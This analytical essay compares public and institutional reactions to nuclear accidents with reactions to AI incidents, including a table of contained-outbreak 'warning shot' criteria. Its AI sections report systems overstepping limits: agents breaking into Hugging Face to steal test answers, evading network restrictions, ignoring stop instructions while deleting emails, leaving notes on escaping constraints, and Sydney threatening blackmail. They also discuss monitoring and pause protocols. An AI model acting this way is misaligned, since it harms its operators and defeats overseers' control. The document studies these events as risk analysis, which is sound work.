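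Perrow's argument depends on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack and no good way to pause. In a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into something the operators don't recognize and don't have time to work out. At TMI-2, a blocked purification system, two closed valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading light were all minor faults, but together they produced a situation that the operators had never trained for. Adding safety devices may not help much, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead somebody. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are a natural result of the system, even if they happen rarely.

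The Kemeny Commission also concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable", as quoted in Physics Today. But it meant that poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room made the accident inevitable, and the industry could improve all of these. Perrow thought that such improvements would leave the basic problem in place.

The Davis-Besse incident of 1977 is weak evidence against Perrow. The same kind of valve stuck open there and an operator caught it in time, but the reactor was running at only 9 percent power. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox warned that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and might have damaged the fuel.

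The later record of American reactors is a stronger objection, since it suggests that better training and instruments helped a good deal. Perrow could reply that he never said how often normal accidents happen, only that they can't be eliminated. That would make his theory consistent with the record, but also less useful. A person deciding how worried to be about a reactor needs to know whether to expect a meltdown every twenty years or every thousand, and they can't work that out from the reactor's complexity and tight coupling.

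## Why did other accidents, and other countries, produce different reactions?

Many Americans dreaded nuclear power before 1979, but that dread alone doesn't seem to have been enough to cause alarm after an accident. At least five serious reactor accidents happened in the 22 years before Three Mile Island, and most people hardly noticed them, although one killed three men and another probably caused more cancer than Three Mile Island did.

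### Five earlier accidents

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England. It burned for about three days and released roughly a thousand times as much radioactive iodine as Three Mile Island. Officials evacuated nobody, but they had farmers pour away milk from about 200 square miles. Later estimates of the resulting cancers range from dozens to a couple of hundred. The milk ban brought the fire newspaper coverage, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret, and it was not released until 1988. Kalmbach's *The Meanings of a Disaster* traces this kind of secrecy in Britain and France to the military origins of their civil nuclear programs. Britain closed the two Windscale reactors and set up a nuclear inspectorate, but kept building nuclear power stations.

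The deadliest American reactor accident happened at SL-1, a small army reactor in the Idaho desert, on January 3, 1961. Three men were reassembling it after a shutdown when one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The power surged in a fraction of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three. Regulators afterwards expected reactors to stay shut down with any one rod fully out. Newspapers reported the deaths, but the accident did not start a national argument about nuclear power.

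Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit, was a breeder reactor, designed to make more fuel than it used. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the reactor ran again from 1970 until it closed in 1972. Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* lists it among several early accidents that attracted little or no attention at the time. It became famous only after 1975, when John Fuller published *We Almost Lost Detroit*, which Governor Thornburgh had read. Michigan newspapers still covered the accident on its fiftieth anniversary, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Media coverage of the commemoration of 50 years since the Fermi 1* (2016).

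On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. According to Walker, the fire burned for seven hours, destroyed about 2,000 cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems and some of another's. Both reactors shut down safely and no radiation escaped. The local sheriff did not hear about the fire until it was over. A General Electric official said that the plant had not been very close to a meltdown, but "I'd just as soon not be that close again".

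The NRC wrote new rules on fire protection after the Browns Ferry fire. It paid much less attention to the other weaknesses the fire had exposed, including poor training, failed communications and county officials who did not know their roles. All three caused trouble again at Three Mile Island four years later.

The same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, but that incident was over in 22 minutes. NRC inspectors studied it and decided that it had no lessons for other plants. James Creswell, an inspector in the agency's Chicago office, disagreed and kept raising it with his superiors. In early March 1979 he met two of the commissioners and recommended shutting Davis-Besse down. On March 29, the day after the core melted at TMI-2, one of the two, John Ahearne, asked the staff for a report.

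### What was different about Three Mile Island?

| | When the public heard | How long the danger lasted | Evacuation | People nearby | Live national coverage | National opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | Within days, but full report secret until 1988 | About three days | None | Farms and small towns | Little | No |
| SL-1 | Promptly | Seconds | None | Almost none | No | No |
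| Fermi 1 | Mostly years later | Minutes | None | Detroit, 30 miles away | No | No |
| Browns Ferry | After the fire | Seven hours | None | Small city of Decatur | No | Yes |
| Davis-Besse | Hardly at all before 1979 | 22 minutes | None | Toledo area | No | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | The same morning | Five days | 144,000 people left | 2 million within 50 miles | Yes | Yes |

Neither a large population nearby nor an organized opposition was enough to cause alarm. Fermi 1 was near a large population, and a national movement against nuclear power already existed at the time of Browns Ferry and Davis-Besse, but none of these three accidents caused it. Secrecy probably helped people forget Windscale, but people also forgot the deaths at SL-1, which the government did not hide.

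Three Mile Island was the only one of the six with a long emergency, live national coverage and an evacuation. The last two depend on the first, because reporters cannot cover an accident live if it ends before they arrive, and few people will leave home over a danger that has already passed. Hundreds of reporters reached the Three Mile Island site while the outcome was still in doubt. The accident took up nearly 40 percent of the evening news in its first week, according to Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*. Windscale also lasted for days, but most people could only read about it afterwards.

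### Did the earlier accidents make people less worried?

The public had not heard of most of these five accidents, so they could not have made people less worried before 1979. Browns Ferry is the best test of whether an earlier accident could reassure people, because the national press covered it and both sides used it in their arguments. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that one electrician with a candle might have refuted the industry's main claim about safety. The NRC and the industry replied that the plant had several layers of protection and that enough of them had worked, which is the kind of ready answer that McGuire's inoculation theory requires.

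The Browns Ferry fire had no visible effect on the polls. Support for new plants in the Harris polls was almost the same in July 1976 as in 1975, though the comparison is rough because sources disagree about whether the 1975 poll came before or after the fire. Still, opposition rose slowly over the next few years, whereas we would expect it to have fallen if the fire had made people less worried.

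Fermi 1 suggests that a contained accident can also cause alarm much later. In 1966, the accident there was seen as a technical problem at an experimental plant. Nine years later, the book *We Almost Lost Detroit* presented it, even in its title, as the near loss of a city. The facts of the accident had not changed, but by then many more people wanted to read about it, and campaigners wanted to use it.

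### How the opposition grew

In a February 1956 poll, 69 percent of Americans said they would not fear a nuclear plant in their community. Early local campaigns stopped reactors at Bodega Bay in California and in New York City, but according to *'We Are All Harrisburg'* (Del Pero, 2015), the first opponents worried mostly about scenery and seldom mentioned safety.

That changed as utilities ordered more and larger reactors in the late 1960s. Critics objected first to the warm water that plants released into rivers, then to their routine releases of radiation, and then to the possibility of a meltdown. A failed experiment helped them argue that a meltdown was possible. In late 1970 and early 1971, government researchers in Idaho drained the water through a break in a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core, then tried to cool it with emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency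 water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was only nine inches tall and differed from a real reactor in many other ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the result quiet, but it leaked.

The commission then held public hearings on emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter. The hearings took up 125 days between January 1972 and July 1973. Critics questioned the government's witnesses under oath, and several of the commission's own experts turned out to doubt its safety rules. There had been no accident, yet the dispute seriously damaged the commission's reputation. A failed test on a model, publicized by organized critics, did more to discredit the authorities than the meltdown at Fermi 1 had.

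The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had only two or three hundred members, wanted more publicity than the hearings were getting. In November 1972 it recruited Ralph Nader, already famous for his campaign on car safety. Two years later he organized a conference that attracted 750 activists and about 80 members of the press. By one estimate, print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400 percent between 1972 and 1976. The movement was less successful with voters. In 1976, restrictions on nuclear power were on the ballot in seven states, and voters rejected them in all seven, by two to one in California. In 1978, however, 63 percent of Montana's voters approved strict limits.

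Opposition to nuclear power extended beyond the left. In Kern County, a very conservative part of California, 70 percent of voters rejected a proposed plant after large farming businesses joined environmentalists in opposing it. At Seabrook, New Hampshire, fishermen who feared the effects of warm water from the plant sided with radical activists. In May 1977, about 2,000 people protested at the site, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them.

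The anti-nuclear movement was weak in Pennsylvania before the accident. On March 27, 1979, the Harrisburg Center for Peace and Justice decided to ask the state for information about low-level radiation from Three Mile Island. The accident began a few hours later. Protest in the area then grew sharply, as the sociologist Edward Walsh documented in a 1981 study that Koopmans and Duyvendak discuss.

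Activists elsewhere also moved quickly, holding ten demonstrations around the country on the weekend of April 7. On May 6, between 65,000 and 75,000 people marched in Washington, the largest protest against nuclear power the country had seen. But the movement gained few new sympathizers. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that sympathy for the movement rose by only 4 points between a 1978 survey and one taken three months after the accident, while neutrality fell from 44 percent to 35. The article describes this as a sign of polarization, but the unsympathetic share rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

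The accident seems to have mobilized existing opponents more than it created new ones. The anti-nuclear movement may have mattered more for how people understood the accident. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* argues that journalists were already used to presenting nuclear power as a runaway technology run by unaccountable officials, and that they covered Three Mile Island the same way. Journalists had no such story to draw on when accidents happened in 1957 and 1961.

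### The same news in other countries

Three Mile Island was major news abroad. In polls after the accident, 97 percent of French people and 82 percent of Japanese people knew of it, and 82 percent of West Germans said they had followed it closely. Resources reports that opposition to nuclear power then rose considerably in Canada and Sweden but hardly changed in Japan and West Germany. In France it may have fallen. The pollsters used different questions and intervals, so only the large differences between countries mean much.

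The French result is strange because French people took the accident seriously. Seventy-six percent called it serious or catastrophic, and only 13 percent thought France was immune from such an accident. Dorothy Nelkin, a Cornell sociologist, writes in Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* that over three-quarters thought a similar accident could happen there and that the public would not be told the truth about it. Yet 45 percent wanted the nuclear program to continue and 37 percent did not, a slightly better result for the program than before the accident. People can evidently believe an accident is possible and distrust the authorities but still support a nuclear program.

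Changes in opinion did not determine policy either. West German opinion barely moved, but the accident happened while an international commission was reviewing plans for a nuclear waste center at Gorleben. More than 50,000 people protested, and the state's prime minister, Ernst Albrecht, said his government could not go ahead against such opposition. This mattered beyond Gorleben because German courts were holding up new reactors until the country had somewhere to put the waste.

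Opinion did shift in Sweden, but the referendum that followed led to more reactors. The Social Democrats had supported nuclear power and were facing an election in September 1979. After the accident they called for a referendum, which kept the issue out of the campaign. Voters chose among three options in March 1980. The Social Democrats and Liberals backed one that would let the country finish its planned reactors, raising the number from 6 to 12, and eventually close them all. It won about 39 percent, barely ahead of an option to stop building and close the existing plants within ten years. Another 19 percent chose a third option that also allowed 12 reactors, so about 58 percent voted to finish them. The historian Arne Kaijser calls it "the referendum that preserved nuclear power" in the title of his chapter in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*.

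France kept building reactors. Nelkin points out that France imported 75 percent of its energy, which gave its government a strong reason to continue, but West Germany imported 58 percent and had a very different nuclear debate. She thinks the political system mattered more. German opponents could use the courts and the state governments, and Swedish opponents had a party in parliament on their side. French protests were just as large, but courts, parties and local councils could not stop a program run from Paris.

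A country could turn against nuclear power without an accident. Austrian voters narrowly blocked a finished nuclear plant in 1978, months before Three Mile Island.

### Why Chernobyl caused protests in some countries and not others

The radioactive cloud from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe in the spring of 1986. Koopmans and Duyvendak, two Dutch sociologists, used the accident to test the idea that people protest when something bad suddenly happens to them. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported between 1975 and 1989 in one national newspaper each from West Germany, Switzerland, France and the Netherlands. After Chernobyl, protests surged in West Germany, and Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations. France had slightly more protests but hardly more participants, and protest in the Netherlands didn't change.

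This order roughly matches average radiation doses, which were higher in Germany and Switzerland than in France and the Netherlands. But dose can't easily explain the reactions, because nobody knew the averages in the first weeks, when there were hot spots all over Europe and parts of France recorded up to 400 times normal radiation. Local differences are also hard to explain by dose. At the Rhine bridge between Kehl and Strasbourg, German officials would not let children play on the grass, while French officials said that lettuces very similar to those across the river were harmless. Germans demonstrated in Saarbrücken against a nuclear plant across the border in France, where hardly anyone protested against it. There were mass protests at Brokdorf, in a lightly affected part of northern Germany, but none at the two Dutch nuclear plants.

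Koopmans and Duyvendak explain the differences by political opportunity, meaning protesters' chance of changing something. German activists had the support of the main opposition party and were already organized against a plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria that would reprocess used nuclear fuel. Less than a month before Chernobyl, 80,000 people had demonstrated there. The Dutch government was about to choose sites for two new plants but postponed the decision shortly before an election, which left protesters with little to oppose. The French movement had collapsed after the Socialists won power in 1981 and broke their promises to it.

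German officials also contradicted each other. The federal government said there was no immediate danger to health, while state and local governments closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables. In Harrisburg in 1979, the company, the governor and the NRC had likewise given residents different advice. In France, the authorities could claim that the cloud had stopped at the border, and no major party challenged them. Disagreement among officials may alarm people more than a single false reassurance, at least until people find out that the reassurance was false.

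In Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood chance even without Chernobyl*, however, the historian Karena Kalmbach says that reactions across Western Europe were quite similar in the first days. If she is right, politics had more influence on whether alarm lasted and turned into protest than on whether people were alarmed at first.

### Does opinion follow policy?

Koopmans and Duyvendak go further and argue that people come to accept nuclear power when they cannot stop it. They compare public opinion in eight countries with how much of its 1974 nuclear plan each country had achieved by 1988. In the two middle columns, a positive number means that more people found the risks unacceptable than found nuclear power worthwhile.

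| Country | 1978 | 1987 | Share of plan achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 132% |
| France | +2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | +10 | 84% |
| West Germany | +11 | +19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | +1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 11% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 0% |

(The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

Opposition fell only in the two countries that built more than they had planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak also note that opinion in 1978 did not predict what happened next, since the French and Belgians were then more opposed than the Italians and Danes. This pattern is suggestive, and it would explain why the French could think an accident likely and still support the program.

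But Italy doesn't fit the argument well. Its voters voted against nuclear power in a November 1987 referendum, and the country then closed all its plants, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). The 1988 figure therefore reflects a decision that voters had helped make, perhaps because of Chernobyl. Causation probably runs both ways, and eight countries are too few to show which direction is stronger.

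### Which features mattered?

Physical harm explains very little of the difference in reactions. Windscale and SL-1 did more harm than Three Mile Island but caused less lasting alarm, and the protests after Chernobyl did not closely track radiation levels. The best-supported explanation for the difference between Three Mile Island and earlier American accidents is that the danger lasted for days while the country watched. Organized opposition seems to matter more for what happens after the initial alarm, because it can turn that alarm into pressure on a particular project, as it did at Gorleben. Whether the pressure changes policy depends on courts, parties and elections.

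These conclusions rest on seven accidents, including Chernobyl, and about a dozen countries. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause. The first three accidents happened when most people admired nuclear power and trusted the government, so almost anything that changed between 1966 and 1979 could explain why Three Mile Island was different. Browns Ferry and Davis-Besse are closer in time to Three Mile Island, but they damaged no fuel and were over before most people heard of them. There has never been a five-day nuclear emergency on live television in a country with no anti-nuclear movement, which would be a better test.

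## How has the public reacted to AI incidents so far?

AI incidents have so far changed the behavior of AI developers more than they have changed public opinion. Since 2023, AI systems have threatened users, deleted a researcher's emails and broken into another company's computers, all against their operators' wishes. None of these episodes is known to have killed anybody, and most, like the Browns Ferry fire, were over before the public heard of them. Pollsters often ask Americans about AI, but they have rarely asked the same question just before and just after an incident. Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI measure opinion at only one point in time, which makes changes hard to track.

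### How Sydney became a joke

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University. In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger recalls that most people weren't too worried, because they knew the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats.

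The pseudonymous writer Gwern uses the Sydney episode in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* to argue that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an incident did serious harm, people would call it a disaster, so a warning shot is by definition an event in which nothing very bad happened. Two people can therefore agree on everything Sydney did and still disagree about whether it was a warning, because one sees a machine trying to manipulate people and the other sees a minor bug that Microsoft can patch. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't specified what evidence would convince them.

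Gwern also expects early warnings to look clumsy and even endearing, like a small child's threat to kill an adult. We laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up into decent adults, but nobody can say the same of AI systems. Microsoft kept patching Sydney, while users set its outbursts to music and spread memes about it. Later models picked up the persona from articles and posts in their training data. In August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern argues that by then nobody could take a new threat from Sydney seriously, because people were used to them.

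This describes normalization well, and Gwern is right that the facts of an incident don't settle what it means. But Gwern also concludes that there will be no warning shots, which doesn't follow just because people can shrug off an incident. Three Mile Island killed nobody, and most Americans still concluded that the same thing could happen at other plants.

Polls don't clearly show how Sydney affected public concern about AI, because the best question has no figure from before the incident. On April 3, 2023, a few weeks after Sydney's threats, the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov found 43 percent that November, and the figure was 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. Pew Research Center has a longer series on a milder question, about AI in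 daily life.

| | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% |
| 2022 | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% in April, 43% in November | 52% |
| 2024 | 36% in November–December | 51% |
| 2025 | Rose between March and June | 50% |
| 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | 52% in June |

Pew's figure rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, but Sydney was only one of several possible causes. ChatGPT became famous over the same period, and prominent researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. In Britain, the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose 10 points, which YouGov (2023) linked to those two developments.

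The later fall from 46 to 36 percent fits the inoculation hypothesis and is too large to be sampling error. But millions of people were also starting to use chatbots for ordinary tasks, which could have calmed them whether or not they had heard of Sydney. YouGov found that worry about extinction rose again between March and June 2025.

### Three incidents in three weeks

Unlike Sydney, which could only write threats, AI agents can act on a computer much as a person would. Krueger, who founded a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, described three incidents involving agents in his March 2026 article, all of which he dates to the previous three weeks. One agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected code it submitted to his project. Another agent, belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk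 and ignored her instructions to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

The harm was small in each case, but Krueger argues that "three in three weeks is a pattern" and calls for a global shutdown of advanced AI development. Three anecdotes can't show that these incidents were becoming more common, because many more people were using agents and reporters were more likely to notice when one misbehaved. Krueger is more convincing when he says that nobody knows how common they are. Companies that run critical infrastructure have to report incidents, but he says AI developers did not have to report theirs or let anyone else investigate them.

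Americans were becoming more negative about AI at the time. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll, released on March 30, in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. Most of those eleven months passed before Krueger's three incidents, so the rise may have come before them too. People also had other reasons to dislike AI. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent expected it to reduce the number of jobs. In April, Fortune (2026) described physical attacks on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and growing anger over data centers' use of water.

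Pew's June survey is more useful because it came after the three incidents. Its figure was only 2 points higher than in 2025, so either the incidents frightened few people or the fright had mostly faded by then.

Another poll suggests that the subject wasn't on most people's minds. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Lakshya Jain reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. Perhaps they expected extinction to be a long way off, or weren't sure enough of their answer to vote on it.

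### An attack and two pauses

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious. OpenAI's models were trying to steal the answers to a test OpenAI had set them. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calls this the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

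People drew opposite conclusions from OpenAI's account, much as Gwern would expect. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that some took it as an admission of failure and others as advertising for a powerful product. One critic objected that saying the model "went rogue" let the company blame the model for a badly run experiment. Platformer titled its article on the reactions "A big week for AI denialism".

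After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let tasks resume one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

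Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored only the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. Afterward, it required monitoring whenever models above a certain capability used tools in training or tests. This monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

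OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. The attack helped put the pause on the national news, and ABC News mentioned the attack in its headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to other systems during testing. Somebody had accidentally given the models internet access, so they had not escaped.

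On September 20, about a month after OpenAI described its stricter controls, those controls failed in a smaller way. An agent in training was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. It did no known damage. In its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that "the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that run and then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more security testing.

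### Did the summer of 2026 frighten people?

Quinnipiac asked its question about daily life again in a poll released on September 30, after both of OpenAI's incidents. 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, down 2 points from March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But this is a weak test of whether the incidents caused alarm, because someone can expect AI to make their job worse without worrying that it will escape.

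In the same poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is much higher than any of YouGov's figures, but Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat, which is easier to agree with than the end of the human race. Quinnipiac also gave no earlier result for comparison.

Polls show no sign of a jump in the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast. In May, before the Hugging Face attack, 71 percent said it was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). In October, 64 percent did (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Different organizations ran the two polls, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell.

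Two YouGov reports suggest growing alarm. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from September 18–21, most of which was conducted before anyone outside OpenAI could have heard about the second incident. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals worried about extinction has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share among conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 percent. If the incidents alone had caused the rise, we would expect at least some increase among conservatives too. Party politics may explain part of the gap, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down.

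In September, people in the AI industry also issued a series of public warnings, and some company leaders called for a slowdown. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both connect their polls with these warnings. The incidents may have prompted some of the warnings and so alarmed the public indirectly. Similarly, at Three Mile Island, most of the people who fled left after officials began to sound worried, two days or more after the core had melted.

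The best evidence on how people respond to an incident itself comes from Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. In the second round of tests in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the firm told people about the Hugging Face attack. It had not expected to need a real example of harm, but found that this one made catastrophic risk plausible to participants, who also brought up *Terminator*, *2001* and other films. Hearing about a contained accident made a larger one easier to believe in, which is the opposite of inoculation. But the second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the story was not the only change between rounds, and reactions in a test session may not last.

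### Inoculation, alarm or inattention?

Until the summer of 2026, the public seems mostly not to have noticed AI incidents. Polls would also have stayed flat if people had been inoculated, meaning that they had learned from earlier incidents that such incidents are survivable, but people can't learn this from incidents they never heard about. The message tests suggest that some people would be alarmed if they did hear. Sydney is the best example of inoculation, since it was widely known and people came to find it funny, but fear of extinction later rose again.

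Alarm has grown since September, at least among liberals. It is too early to say whether it will last, and the warnings may have done more to cause it than the incidents did. The public is more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI escaping. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

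Support for AI regulation is broad. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In 1979, most Americans likewise wanted stricter control of nuclear plants, and few wanted to close them. It is unclear how much of the support for AI regulation is due to the incidents, because these polls have no matching figures from before July.

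### Developers and governments

The developers' reaction looks most like alarm. OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence of this than its statements, since it says the new safeguards were very costly and delayed its research. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had already called for a global pause in AI development, so some of the industry's alarm came from its models' capabilities rather than any accident.

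The US government has done much less. In early August it briefed some companies on a framework for reviewing advanced models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Companies didn't know how long a review would take or who would see their models. Participation was voluntary, and two weeks later the government had still not published the details. The framework came within weeks of the July attack, so it could have been a response, but it may well have been in preparation already. Trump argues that slowing down would help China. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI, and that about eight in ten think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep the technology under human control.

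State politicians have responded more quickly to complaints about data centers. By April, New York had proposed a three-year moratorium on new data center permits, for reasons unrelated to AI systems escaping control.

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors and decided when to start again. In 2026, OpenAI itself decided when to pause its training and what it had to fix before resuming.

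## Which of these features could a contained AI outbreak share?

A contained AI outbreak could share most of the features that made Three Mile Island alarming, but it wouldn't necessarily. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had only some of them. Before that attack, some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

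### Two earlier analyses

In 2022 a research fellow spent about 50 hours studying what Three Mile Island implies for AI, and drew seven lessons:

1. A warning shot can move public opinion a long way.
2. Its physical size doesn't determine how much attention it gets.
3. Fiction and news coverage shape the reaction.
4. Distrust of the authorities makes the reaction stronger.
5. People can fear a technology without understanding it.
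6. Campaigners achieve more if they have allies.
7. Laws passed in response to a complicated technology will probably be ineffective, and the industry may do better by itself.

The history of nuclear accidents supports the second and fifth lessons well. SL-1 killed three men without causing lasting alarm, and many people who feared reactors in 1979 wrongly thought they could explode like bombs. The evidence for the lesson about fiction is weaker, because nobody has separated the effect of *The China Syndrome* from that of the accident. The last lesson seems too pessimistic about government. Many of the NRC's new rules fixed specific failures, and at Peach Bottom the industry's own inspectors got results only after the NRC closed the plant.

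A framework published in 2026 lists what an AI warning shot would need in order to bring about effective action, which it defines as restraints on AI development strong enough to prevent human extinction. It grades pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, but leaves rogue AI for future work. The grades in this table therefore do not come from that framework.

| Criterion | What it requires | Three Mile Island | A contained AI outbreak |
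|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Such an event could plausibly happen | Pass | Pass: small ones already have |
| Timely | There is still time to act | Pass | Uncertain: a system nobody can contain might soon follow |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Pass | Uncertain: depends on whether it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | The effects come quickly | Pass | Uncertain: it could take days or months |
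| Unexpected | People see something they had thought implausible | Pass | Uncertain: they have heard many warnings |
| Attributed to AI | People connect the harm with AI | Pass (with nuclear power) | Uncertain: they may blame a software fault or careless staff |
| Backlash | People turn against further development | Partly | Uncertain: they may want more AI for defense |
| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready | Partly | Partly: Congress has bills, but regulators are weak |

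Most of the grades are uncertain because contained outbreaks could differ widely. Meeting the criteria also doesn't guarantee that a technology will be stopped. As the third column shows, Three Mile Island passes six of the eight criteria and partly meets the other two, yet the country kept its reactors running. An AI outbreak that met the criteria equally well might lead to better-supervised AI development rather than a halt.

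The framework's most useful comparison is between two cyberattacks. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers lined up for gasoline. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was more sophisticated and cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it. At Three Mile Island, too, precautions disrupted far more lives than radiation did. An AI outbreak might frighten people mostly through the effort to contain it, for example if hospitals and banks had to disconnect their computers.

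### Comparing the features

The Three Mile Island accident happened at one site run by one company. An AI outbreak would probably also start at one company, which the public could blame. The National Interest (2026) argues that AI models "are not forces of nature", because in July somebody had lowered the models' safety limits, designed the test environment and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. But if people blame one careless company, they may not worry about the others. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission prevented this by also blaming the regulators and manufacturers. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 article on why the July attack got so much attention, reports that Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's announcement and found three similar incidents.

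Unlike the Three Mile Island plant, an AI outbreak would have no single location once the copies had spread, so people wouldn't know whether they were in danger or where to go to escape it.

**Days of uncertainty.** The July attack lasted for days, but the public learned of it only after it was over. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says OpenAI apparently didn't know its models had got out until roughly a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the break-in. For the public, the attack therefore resembled the Browns Ferry fire more than Three Mile Island.

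An outbreak that people discovered while it was still spreading would be very different. At Three Mile Island, engineers could measure the hydrogen bubble and announce that it had gone, but nobody could be sure they had found every copy of an AI model. Officials might also spend days worrying about something the copies couldn't do, just as the NRC worried about an explosion that couldn't happen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how the world would shut down a capable AI system that had copied itself onto outside computers. Officials would therefore probably have to improvise, as they did around Harrisburg.

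**Contradictory officials.** Accounts conflicted after the July attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the test system "highly isolated", while a security researcher told Kahn and Forlini that he strongly suspected a failure of OpenAI's controls. According to CNAS, an OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening for a while, and Reuters reported that an agent had left notes on how future versions of itself could escape the company's constraints.

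In 1979 the governor and the NRC disagreed about whether families should leave home that day, which is much more frightening than a dispute over what has already happened. An AI outbreak would produce the same kind of conflict only if officials had to tell people what to do, such as whether to stay offline or withdraw cash.

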